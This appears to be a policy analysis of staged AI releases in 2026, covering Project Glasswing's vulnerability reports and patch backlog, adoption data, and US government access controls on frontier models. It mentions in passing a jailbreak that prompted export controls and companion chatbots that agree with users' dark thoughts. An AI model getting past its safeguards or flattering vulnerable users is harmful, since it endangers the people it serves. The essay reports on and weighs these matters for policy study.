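The first reason no longer explains much. Even if all 629 patches in the November count had gone to the 1,596 reports sent by May 22, more than 900 of those reports would still have been open after five months. Duplicates and unannounced fixes would reduce that number, but probably not by enough to make it small. Between May 22 and the November count, the number of reports grew by six to seven for every patch. Maintainers were patching just under 100 flaws a month, and at that pace they would need almost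 four years to clear the reports they already had.

### Why the fix counts mislead

A much lower figure than 629 also circulated in November. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 fixes against 37,966 findings, or about 0.6%, and calls this "a staggering failure".

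Both counts come from Anthropic's own data, and the gap between them is not new. Garrity (2026) pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that in September the dashboard showed 421 patches while the ledger showed 202. He suspected that the ledger was partly AI-generated and that nobody had checked it properly. The difference affects one of his main conclusions. According to the ledger, maintainers fixed only 15 more flaws between September and November, which would mean repair had practically stopped, but according to the dashboard they fixed about 200 more.

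Whichever count is right, dividing it by all the findings makes the repair work look worse than it was, because maintainers had been told about only 5,087 of them. By the dashboard's count, they had patched about 12% of those. Anthropic also has to search for unannounced patches and probably misses some.

Neither count includes the partners' repairs to their own code. Mozilla alone made 271 fixes, more than the total marked as fixed in the ledger. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for businesses, used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its launch. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies repairing their own software. Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with an average of around 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Hackaday credits AI tools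 in general for the increase, so Glasswing's share of it is unknown.

In other ways the counts overstate what Glasswing achieved. The 37,966 findings are only candidates, and the dashboard includes those of other Claude models. The 2,100 repairs made with Claude Security used Opus 4.7, which was already generally available, so they support wide access more than a restricted stage. The dashboard also records when maintainers release a patch but not how many users have installed it, so a flaw counted as patched can remain dangerous for months.

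That last step matters more now that models can turn published fixes into attacks before users update, as Epoch AI found in October. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports Google's finding that at least one criminal or spying operation no longer needs a person to turn a new patch into an attack.

### What the critics say

The security expert Bruce Schneier objected early on that outsiders could not check Anthropic's claims. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the project a fantastic public relations move, noted that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and thought there was "something fishy about the data". He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

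Anthropic's ledger partly addresses this. For each finding, the company publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description, so that anyone can later verify that the description hasn't changed. But readers can't judge from the hash whether a flaw is real or serious, and the details come out only after the disclosure period ends.

Garrity agrees that AI is good at finding flaws, but doubts that these ones were as dangerous as Anthropic suggested. He traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited two of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because that share, 0.45%, doesn't look unusually low. Hackaday puts the whole catalogue at roughly 95,000 entries for the year, of which around 200, or about 0.2%, appear on the US government's list of exploited flaws. The comparison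 is rough, since the two lists of exploited flaws are different and two cases are very few. The programme has also worked if maintainers repair a flaw before anyone attacks it.

His complaint about severity is stronger. As of September, among flaws that maintainers had also rated, Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical. The maintainers agreed that severity was high or critical for only 51.3%. Help Net Security describes a case involving Temporal, a system for running business processes, in which Mythos Preview rated a flaw critical because an attacker could control other customers' work. The maintainers scored it 2.3, a low severity, because the attacker would already need a privileged internal password. The model had read the code correctly but misjudged how people use it. A volunteer working through the reports in order of the model's ratings would spend time on the wrong ones.

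Garrity also treats the ledger's roughly 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic waited to report them. He seems to be mistaken about most of them, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates therefore mostly show that the company was counting some bugs twice. His underlying worry is still sound. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched when Anthropic's report arrived. The team behind OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, has repeatedly seen researchers independently find a bug that AI had already identified. It now plans to release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

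### One maintainer's inbox

The most detailed account from a project receiving vulnerability reports comes from curl, a data transfer tool that many other programs rely on. When Mythos Preview first examined curl, it reported five vulnerabilities, of which one turned out to be real. In October the project signed up for Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to maintainers without human review, and on November 5 it received 45 reports in a single email.

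Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, discusses the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The team accepted five of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 described ordinary bugs, three described things that were not bugs, and one proposed a repair that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks far too many of them classify bugs as vulnerabilities. He also complains about their length. Eleven of the bugs were still unrepaired when he wrote, and he may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

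Other evidence on the scanner is more favourable. Professional testers checked 97 findings from an early version, all rated high or critical in severity, across 48 projects. They judged 85 good enough to disclose, 11 real but already known or reported, and one wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, says in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

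The two results are compatible. Anthropic's test covered the findings its model rated most serious, while 44 of the 45 findings in curl had a low rating from the start. Curl has also raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, and researchers have searched its code for years. A neglected project might well contain worse flaws and would have fewer people to fix them.

### The shortage of people

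Anthropic says few flaws have been repaired because finding them has become easy, while checking, reporting and fixing them still takes human work. In May, some maintainers were already asking the company to send reports more slowly. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by October the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws, had manually reviewed only about 6,000 and was still short of people to check them. OSS Scanner removes that delay by giving the checking to maintainers. This helps projects with time to spare, and Anthropic says the service is meant for those that can already keep up with their serious reports. At other projects, the reports would wait for maintainers to check them instead of waiting for Anthropic.

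Maintainers' accounts support this explanation. OpenSSL's security inbox went from around nine messages a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the Linux kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". He blamed duplicate reports from people who had run the same AI tools. Curl took a break from security reports in the summer, and the group that catalogues vulnerabilities for many JavaScript projects did the same from September 17 to October 6. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that no emergency occurred during that break, and the group still published a record 34 vulnerabilities in September.

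If patching is the bottleneck, a longer restricted stage helps only a little. At the pace since May, another month of restriction would give open-source projects time for about 100 more patches, and thousands of reports would still be waiting. Adding people to write and test patches would help more. The companies and governments that depend on the software could pay these people whether or not anyone restricts a model.

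### Programmes to speed up repair

Some of them have begun to. The largest programme is Lightwell, for which IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. Customers report flaws in open-source components, and Red Hat writes repairs that fit the older versions those customers still run. Infosecurity Magazine reports that by October the programme had repaired over 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries. That is respectable compared with the 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard, but not much for so many engineers, even allowing for the extra work of repairing old software.

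Athena, run by the security company Chainguard, began after the banks BNY and JPMorganChase used advanced models to find flaws in open-source packages that they could not fix themselves. Members pool their findings, Chainguard patches the software privately, and members get the repaired versions before the flaws become public. In July Chainguard's chief executive said Athena had "processed" over 40,000 vulnerabilities. Processing could mean anything from logging a report to repairing a flaw, so that number shouldn't be compared with counts of fixes.

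The Linux Foundation's Akrites aims to give open-source projects a shared team for handling reports of flaws and a standard way of disclosing them. The US government's Gold Eagle, launched in July, is supposed to become a clearinghouse for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. A group of financial firms and the chip company Nvidia have also started alliances. Most of these efforts were only months old by November, and their announcements focus more on money and members than on repairs.

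Many Glasswing partners also use Mythos Preview to write patches. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished reviewing and testing them. This could save days when attackers are already using a flaw. But curl's backwards report is a good reason to keep a person in the process, because an AI that misunderstands a program can make it less secure.

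### Preparation outside software

There seems to be no documented case of a school, a regulator or an employer outside the security field using a restricted stage to change how it works before a model became generally available, though one may have done so without writing it up. The closest examples concern computer security. A bank in Glasswing used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, and Gold Eagle is a government's attempt to prepare for cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published two months before Glasswing began, describes efforts to make society more resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested" (*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)).

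This is partly because software is unusually easy to prepare. Engineers can run the dangerous model on their own code, get a list of faults and fix them. A head teacher with early access to the same model would learn that it writes good essays, but not which homework to stop setting or how to persuade parents and examiners to accept the change. Much of that work depends on other institutions, which would also need to know about the model.

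Preparation may not require early access. Bernardi and colleagues mention that, well before Mythos Preview existed, two American research agencies paid for work on protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding software flaws. Similarly, an exam board that learned in April what students would be able to use by autumn could move more of the next year's marks to supervised exams without using the model.

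## Whether release or adoption sets the pace of social change

Diffusion is the spread of access to a technology, and for hosted software it can happen in an afternoon. Adoption is the technology's use in work and life, which depends on habits, budgets and laws. If adoption sets the pace of social change, delaying release by a few weeks hardly matters. For example, an exam board needs a warning about a new model in April only if many pupils will be using it by autumn.

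### From invention to everyday use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that adoption sets the pace. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades. They divide a technology's path into steps. Invention produces a new method, such as the language model, and innovation turns it into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. As adoption grows, companies, social norms and laws may have to change too. They call this wider process "diffusion", using the word to mean more than the spread of access. Narayanan gives programming as an example in slides with the same title. Language models are the invention, a code editor with AI built in is the product, and early adopters use such products to make simple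 apps for themselves.

Development and adoption each take time, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A program can learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because a car that is still learning can kill someone. Hospitals have similar reasons for caution. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had been trained to use signs that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow wherever mistakes are this dangerous. They expect the large economic effects to take decades even if AI methods improve very quickly, because most of the obstacles are outside the technology and better models don't remove them.

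"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that counts of users exaggerate how far adoption has gone. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but mostly so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The newsletter of the same name adds that almost a year after ChatGPT began offering "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

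The last example also shows how quickly a barrier to adoption can be removed. In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to think, and use of reasoning models rose dramatically. OpenAI has since tried something similar with its "dots", agents that run all the time and act without being prompted. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that dots are switched on by default for companies on the ChatGPT Enterprise plan. Nobody at these companies has to decide to install an agent, though staff still have to trust one with real work.

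Others dispute the whole account. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields, but accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of using this point to play down AI's impact. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues that adoption has been fast, and notes that the combined revenue of the major AI companies grew more than tenfold in two years.

### How factories got electric motors

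In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) used the slow adoption of electricity to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the 1980s. Edison's first central power stations date from 1881, but in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the motors' share of factory power at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

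In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. When factories switched to electricity, many owners at first kept the shafts and used each electric motor to turn a shaft for a group of machines. The larger gains came when every machine got its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) found that this saved energy but, more importantly, let industry produce more with the same workers and capital. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order of the work, and one department could stop for changes while the rest kept running.

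David's main explanation for the delay, quoted by Pethokoukis (2023) in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, is that replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable. Owners also needed architects and engineers who knew the new design, which they could learn only by building such factories. Electricity became much cheaper from about 1914 to 1917. Then mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the 1920s real industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which David and Wright think encouraged firms to reorganise. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

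Electric motors took about 38 years from the first power stations to supply half of factory power. A 13-day delay at the start would have been about a thousandth of that time. AI should spread faster, because offices already have computers and don't need new buildings. But the electrical figures measure the share of factory power that motors supplied, so the closest equivalent for AI is its share of working hours. On that measure, AI in 2024 was roughly where electric motors were in 1899.

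### What the adoption figures count

Recent figures for AI adoption range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten, depending on who is counting and what they count.

| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users, worldwide | 100 million (November 2023) | Over 1.2 billion (December 2026) |
| US adults who say someone in their household used AI in the past two months | | 57% (June 2025) |
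| US workers who use generative AI at work, averaged across 143 occupations | | 45% (August 2025 to May 2026) |
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (September to October 2026) |
| The same, with 250 or more staff | | 40.7% (October 2026) |
| US businesses that pay for AI | | Over 50% (September 2026) |
| Small businesses in a Goldman Sachs programme that use AI | 56% (2024) | 86% (August 2026) |
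| The same, with AI fully integrated into core operations | | 15% (August 2026) |
| Organisations in McKinsey's survey that regularly use AI | | Nearly 90% (2026) |
| The same, reporting a positive effect on earnings | | 37% (2026) |

OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). About one user in twelve therefore pays, and a person who asks for one recipe counts as a weekly user. Growth is still fast. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in two months. The household figure comes from the US Census Bureau, as cited in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026).

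The Census Bureau also surveys businesses every two weeks, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the answers. These percentages are lower partly because the survey counts every business equally, whatever its size. If nine firms with five employees each don't use AI and one with a hundred does, only 10% of the firms use it, but that firm employs 69% of the workers. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary of a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when weighted by employment. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found much higher use at large firms. He also shows that older Census figures are no guide to the trend, because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and it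 now asks about any business function.

The higher percentages for businesses come from different questions or less typical samples. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts firms that pay for AI. Its data seem to come from Ramp, a provider of business payment cards whose customers may well be keener on new software than the average firm. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its own training programme, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

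Using AI is also easier than making money from it. McKinsey figures cited in Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* show a gap of about 50 percentage points between the share of organisations that use AI regularly and the share that see any benefit to earnings. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* found that 44% of small businesses surveyed reported a positive financial impact and 27% reported no impact so far. This resembles early electric factories, whose owners had bought motors but not yet rearranged the machines. Fullstory, which sells software to businesses, says those that get real value from AI tend to rebuild their work around it.

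The Census share of businesses using AI rose by 7.3 percentage points in just under 11 months. At that pace, half of American businesses would be using AI by late 2029, seven years after ChatGPT appeared. That is much faster than electrification, though using AI once in two weeks is a far lower standard than running half a factory on electricity. The full effects may still take "decades", but the first ones may come much sooner.

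### Young workers and the jobs they don't get

Some of AI's first effects on employment may already be visible among young workers. The best-known evidence is "Canaries", a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that used payroll records to compare workers in jobs that AI can do with workers in other jobs. Its August 2026 update put employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement.

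Dominski, Boes and Lee (*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, 2026) looked for the same pattern in the US government's monthly survey of about 60,000 households. They split the tasks of nearly 900 occupations into 99,157 smaller ones. Three language models then rated how much time AI could save on each task, whether it could finish the task alone, and whether people kept an advantage. The models did this for four generations of AI, from before chatbots to the agents of 2026, so each occupation got a score for how much its exposure had risen. Language models may be poor judges of their own abilities, but the scores have a correlation of 0.71 with how many workers in each occupation say they use AI.

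The researchers then compared employment in the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026. Occupations with a larger rise in exposure had no significant overall job loss or rise in unemployment. But the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for every 12 points of extra exposure on a 100-point scale, roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computer job. The decline was mostly in clerical and customer service work, among young people without a degree. Programmers, who get most of the public attention, contributed little to it. Graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same occupations.

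Unemployment among young people who had already worked in these occupations didn't rise, so firms seem to be hiring fewer beginners instead of dismissing the ones they have. Small firms in the PYMNTS survey were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid someone off. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners who used AI reported no change in their workforce, 6% had cut staff and 5% had added some.

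Economists still dispute whether AI caused the decline. Some think it began before ChatGPT, and others blame remote work, which has grown in many of the same jobs and might, for example, make it harder for firms to train beginners. When Dominski and colleagues allowed for how much remote work had changed in each occupation, the decline stayed almost the same. When they also allowed for how common remote work was to begin with, the decline shrank by up to half and the estimate became less precise. The same method found no such pattern between 2017 and 2022. So remote work could explain a good part of the decline but probably not all of it, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the rest.

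Other data show smaller effects. Dominski and colleagues cite Fairlie and Wu (2026), who found no rise in unemployment among recent American graduates up to the summer of 2026. They also cite several studies of official records in the Nordic countries that found little effect on young workers. Fairlie and Wu's result doesn't contradict the fall in hiring, which is mostly among people without degrees. The Nordic results are harder to reconcile with it, unless employers there have used AI differently.

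### Harms that need many users and harms that need few

Job losses of this kind require wide adoption. A school leaver's prospects suffer when thousands of firms use chatbots to answer customers, not when one does. Delaying one model by two weeks would delay adoption by at most two weeks, and probably less, because employers can keep adopting existing models.

Much longer delays might matter. The decline among young workers was 3% to 5% in comparisons that ended in 2025 and about 8% in those that ended in 2026, after agents reached the workplace. If the agents are responsible, several years of slower progress could have prevented or at least postponed some of those job losses. Wide adoption may also depend on fewer decisions than the term suggests, because a few large employers account for a lot of customer service work and large firms are adopting AI fastest.

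Even so, governments have years to influence adoption, and many places to do it. The losses seem to fall on people who never get hired, so redundancy pay and retraining for dismissed staff would miss most of those affected. Paid apprenticeships in the affected occupations would reach more. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend training and stronger social safety nets, and note that rules can speed adoption as well as slow it. In 2000, for example, an American law made electronic signatures valid, which helped online commerce grow. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that under 3% of workers leave a disrupted job each year, which suggests that policies to help workers would have to last for decades.

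Release sets the pace when a few users are enough to cause harm, as in a cyberattack. Suppose one person in a million would use a certain model for a serious attack. A restricted stage with 50 vetted organisations would probably include nobody like that. After general release, there would be a 63% chance of at least one among the first million customers, and about 1,200 among 1.2 billion weekly users. A criminal gang can also start without consulting an insurer or retraining staff, as a large company might have to.

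Narayanan and Kapoor would still rely mainly on other defences. They argue that a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so email filters, safer browsers and staff training protect people better than refusals by the model. They also think that AI which finds software flaws tends to favour defenders. Both points have some force, but their own account of adoption weakens their case here. The gang can attack as soon as it has the model, while thousands of hospitals and councils have to buy the filter, install the update and train the staff. Because attack needs far fewer adopters than defence, a head start helps more against hackers than against unemployment.

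Their claim that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment also looks weaker after the Hugging Face attack, which came mainly from a model OpenAI had never released.

### Companion chatbots and AI-written persuasion

Companion chatbots fit neither group well. A chatbot that agrees with a lonely teenager's every dark thought can harm that teenager even if nobody else uses it and no employer or legislature changes anything. But the total harm depends on how many people use such chatbots habitually. Narayanan and Kapoor list companion chatbots among the social effects that surprised most observers, along with the delusions that some users develop after long conversations with an overly agreeable chatbot. An earlier case suggests why testing missed these effects. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot became erratic in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected people to talk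 to it for so long.

A short restricted stage would not help much in finding harms that are rare or slow to develop. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 5,000 people has about a 5% chance of including even one such case, and the trial may end before the harm develops. A developer would do better to give the new version to 1% of ordinary users and follow them for several months. With 1.2 billion users, that would be 12 million people and about 120 serious cases, enough to notice if the developer looks for them and compares these users with the rest. Those 120 people would still have been harmed, so the method is defensible only for dangers that the developer could not have found more safely.

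It is harder to tell whether release or adoption sets the pace of AI-written persuasion, because one operator with one account can write to millions of people. A restricted stage could keep such an operator out for a while. But the operator also needs an audience, and social media companies and email providers strongly influence whether the messages arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. They gave little weight to experiments in which people gave up nothing by changing their minds, or gave up a £20 bonus that went to charity. But a voter gives up almost nothing by switching parties, so the prediction offers little reassurance about elections even if it is right. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that year that the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had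 not materialised.

Persuasion may not need an outside operator. A popular assistant with a slight political slant, whether or not its developer intended one, can influence people who came to it for help with something else. The comparison with electricity fails here because a factory owner who bought a better motor in 1925 changed only one factory, and every other owner had to make the same decision separately. ChatGPT's users have already adopted it, so when OpenAI replaces the model behind it, hundreds of millions of people can be using the new one within days without having decided to. Release and adoption therefore happen almost together when a developer updates a product people already rely on, though the developer can still choose how many users get the update first.

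## Who decides who gets access, and on what evidence

In 2026 the developer usually chose the first users in a restricted stage and decided when everyone else could follow, though the US government sometimes took part and outside evaluators supplied some of the evidence. Four questions help in judging these arrangements: whether outsiders can check the evidence, whether they can change the decision, who goes without access, and who is accountable for a mistake.

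### Developers and their tiers

A developer's safety framework is a set of written rules that link test results to precautions. The developer tests a model in a dangerous field such as hacking, compares the results with thresholds it set beforehand, and applies the safeguards for the threshold the model has reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. The 2025 version required OpenAI to have adequate safeguards in place before releasing a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

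A rating of this kind doesn't settle which customers get the model, so OpenAI offers similar abilities under different permissions. Ordinary customers get a guarded model such as GPT-6 Astra, vetted security workers can join Daybreak Blue or Red, and selected Red customers were the first to get GPT-6 Cyber. Google similarly splits Gemini 4 Argon into a general version and one reserved for Fairwind.

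These tiers depend on good vetting. Suppose 10,000 people apply and ten of them are criminals. If the developer's checks stop nine of the ten but turn away 5% of honest applicants, the developer admits one criminal and rejects about 500 honest people. Stricter checks might stop the last criminal, but they would also reject more honest people, probably starting with those who have no well-known employer to vouch for them.

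Developers have published much more about how users get access during a restricted stage than about what would end that stage. OpenAI promised wider access to Astra "over the coming days" and to GPT-6 Cyber "over the coming weeks", but didn't tie either release to a test. Anthropic linked wider access to models like Claude Mythos Preview to better safeguards, but gave no figure for how well those safeguards had to work.

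A developer could end a stage on a fixed date, when its filters pass a test, when defenders have made enough repairs, or when a rival offers the same capability. A fixed date would end the stage even if there were bad news, and a test of the filters is only as trustworthy as whoever runs it. Waiting for repairs could take years at the pace of open-source patching since May. Waiting for a rival, which is partly why GPT-2's staged release ended, leaves the timing to the least cautious company. A combination would probably work best, such as a promise to end the stage after 90 days unless an independent tester finds that the filters don't work.

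Outsiders can read the test results that developers publish, but they can't repeat the tests without access to the model. The usual argument for involving a government is that a developer may lose customers and reputation over a bad decision, but much of the harm falls on people who never dealt with the company.

### The executive order of June 2

President Trump gave the US government a formal role on June 2, 2026, by signing Executive Order 14409. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* sets out the three parts of its voluntary framework:

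- A developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model".
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
- It can work with the government to choose those trusted partners.

The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. The decision depends on a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would apparently not be covered.

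The AI executive order creates no licensing power. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues quote a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also has no penalty for companies that don't take part, but Levi and colleagues warn that these companies may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

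The 30 days were a compromise. An earlier draft allowed up to 90, and technology companies had asked for 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. Thirty days is still longer than some head starts in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had spent the 30 days after its announcement showing the model only to the government, GPT-5.5 would have been on sale for two weeks before Project Glasswing's partners could start work. Federal agencies could have used the time to protect their own systems, but other organisations maintain most of the software that hospitals and banks run.

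Sam Altman of OpenAI said the order "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called it a step in the right direction but wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. Others thought it already gave officials too much influence. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, who feared that officials could use their say over trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict, and was challenging in court the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology.

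### Claude Fable 5 and the 90-minute deadline

On June 12, ten days after the order, the government used export controls, a much older and stronger power. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing in the nonprofit's lawsuit for government records, states that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and that the government had never before used this authority to control access to a model.

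Five Democratic senators described what followed in an August 3 letter (U.S. Senate, 2026). The directive also covered foreign nationals working inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The company and the department then negotiated in private. On June 26 the government let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls completely, 18 days after imposing them.

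The government cited an undisclosed national security concern to justify the directive. According to the senators, later accounts described the concern as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting a model past some of its safeguards. A jailbreak in a very capable model can be serious, but outsiders can't judge this one without knowing what it let people do, how many people could use it, and how quickly Anthropic could have blocked it.

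It is also hard to understand why the directive applied only to foreign nationals. As written, it would have left the flaw open to American criminals, which makes little sense if the flaw was dangerous enough to justify a 90-minute deadline. If the flaw was minor, the directive was far too broad. Perhaps export control was the only power the department could use that quickly. A good emergency power would let officials order a company to repair or restrict one function of a model, and would require the officials to give their reasons within a few days.

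The senators accepted that the government may have had real security concerns, and focused on the process. They argued that customers and allies will turn to Chinese models if they can't predict when an American one will become unavailable, and pointed out that the share price of one Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the suspension. A share price is weak evidence that customers were leaving, but the general worry is reasonable, because a company that had built its customer service on Fable 5 could not have planned for an 18-day outage.

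The company Legion LegalTech sued the government on June 23, but the controls ended a week later, before the courts could help. The senators asked the administration to explain how a developer could see the case against it, submit technical evidence and appeal. They also asked what would lead officials to narrow or lift a restriction, which is the government's version of an exit criterion.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved partners

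On June 26, the day some partners regained access to Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request. About 20 organisations reportedly had access. Protect Democracy says the government vetted these partners, and notes that neither their names nor the selection criteria are public. OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9, after working closely with officials, according to Forlini (2026) in Fortune.

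OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had good reason to cooperate because two weeks earlier it had seen a rival lose two of its best models worldwide in an afternoon. The senators seem to have had this kind of pressure in mind. They asked what legal authority officials relied on for telling a company, even informally, to modify a model, and for raising the prospect of export controls if it didn't. A White House official said in July that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". That was an accurate description of the June order, but it left out what else the government could do.

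OpenAI complied but objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. In June it had called for mandatory pre-release testing of the most powerful models by the government's testing centre, CAISI, together with independent audits, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The two positions are consistent because a mandatory test determines whether a model is safe enough to release, whereas in June officials were approving individual customers. The Decoder also suggests a self-interested motive, since mandatory tests would favour large companies that can easily afford them.

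The practice seems to have continued anyway. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an unsigned Bot Mutiny article based on a government letter, reports that the government listed 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The messages were sent between June 25 and September 17, the last of them ten weeks after GPT-5.6 went on general sale. According to the letter, the partners' names derive from confidential customer lists, which suggests developers supplied the candidates and officials cleared them. This makes it harder for officials to favour their friends, but it favours organisations that are already customers, so a small hospital network with no contract would have little chance of being cleared.

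### The framework nobody can read

The June order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that they had finished on time but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through the framework with several large technology companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Smaller and open-source developers were largely absent from these conversations, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026).

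More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. In a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, they warned that secrecy would probably reduce public trust in the government. Protect Democracy had already sued on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to government records unless an exemption applies. It told the court that California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

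Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that almost all of the 132 pages in the government's first response were redacted. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on October 30 the government refused to release any part of another 30 records, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

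The list of withheld records includes a seven-page framework dated July 31 and messages clearing trusted partners, the first from June 25. Officials were therefore approving users for five weeks before the framework was final. The only record the government identified as covering its legal authority is a draft of the executive order from May 24, nine days before Trump signed the final version.

The government's reasons for secrecy have changed. In TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, a White House spokesperson suggests that at least some of the material is unclassified, but that this is no reason to "broadcast" it. In October the government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Protect Democracy argues that the order was supposed to keep only the benchmarking method secret. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the question.

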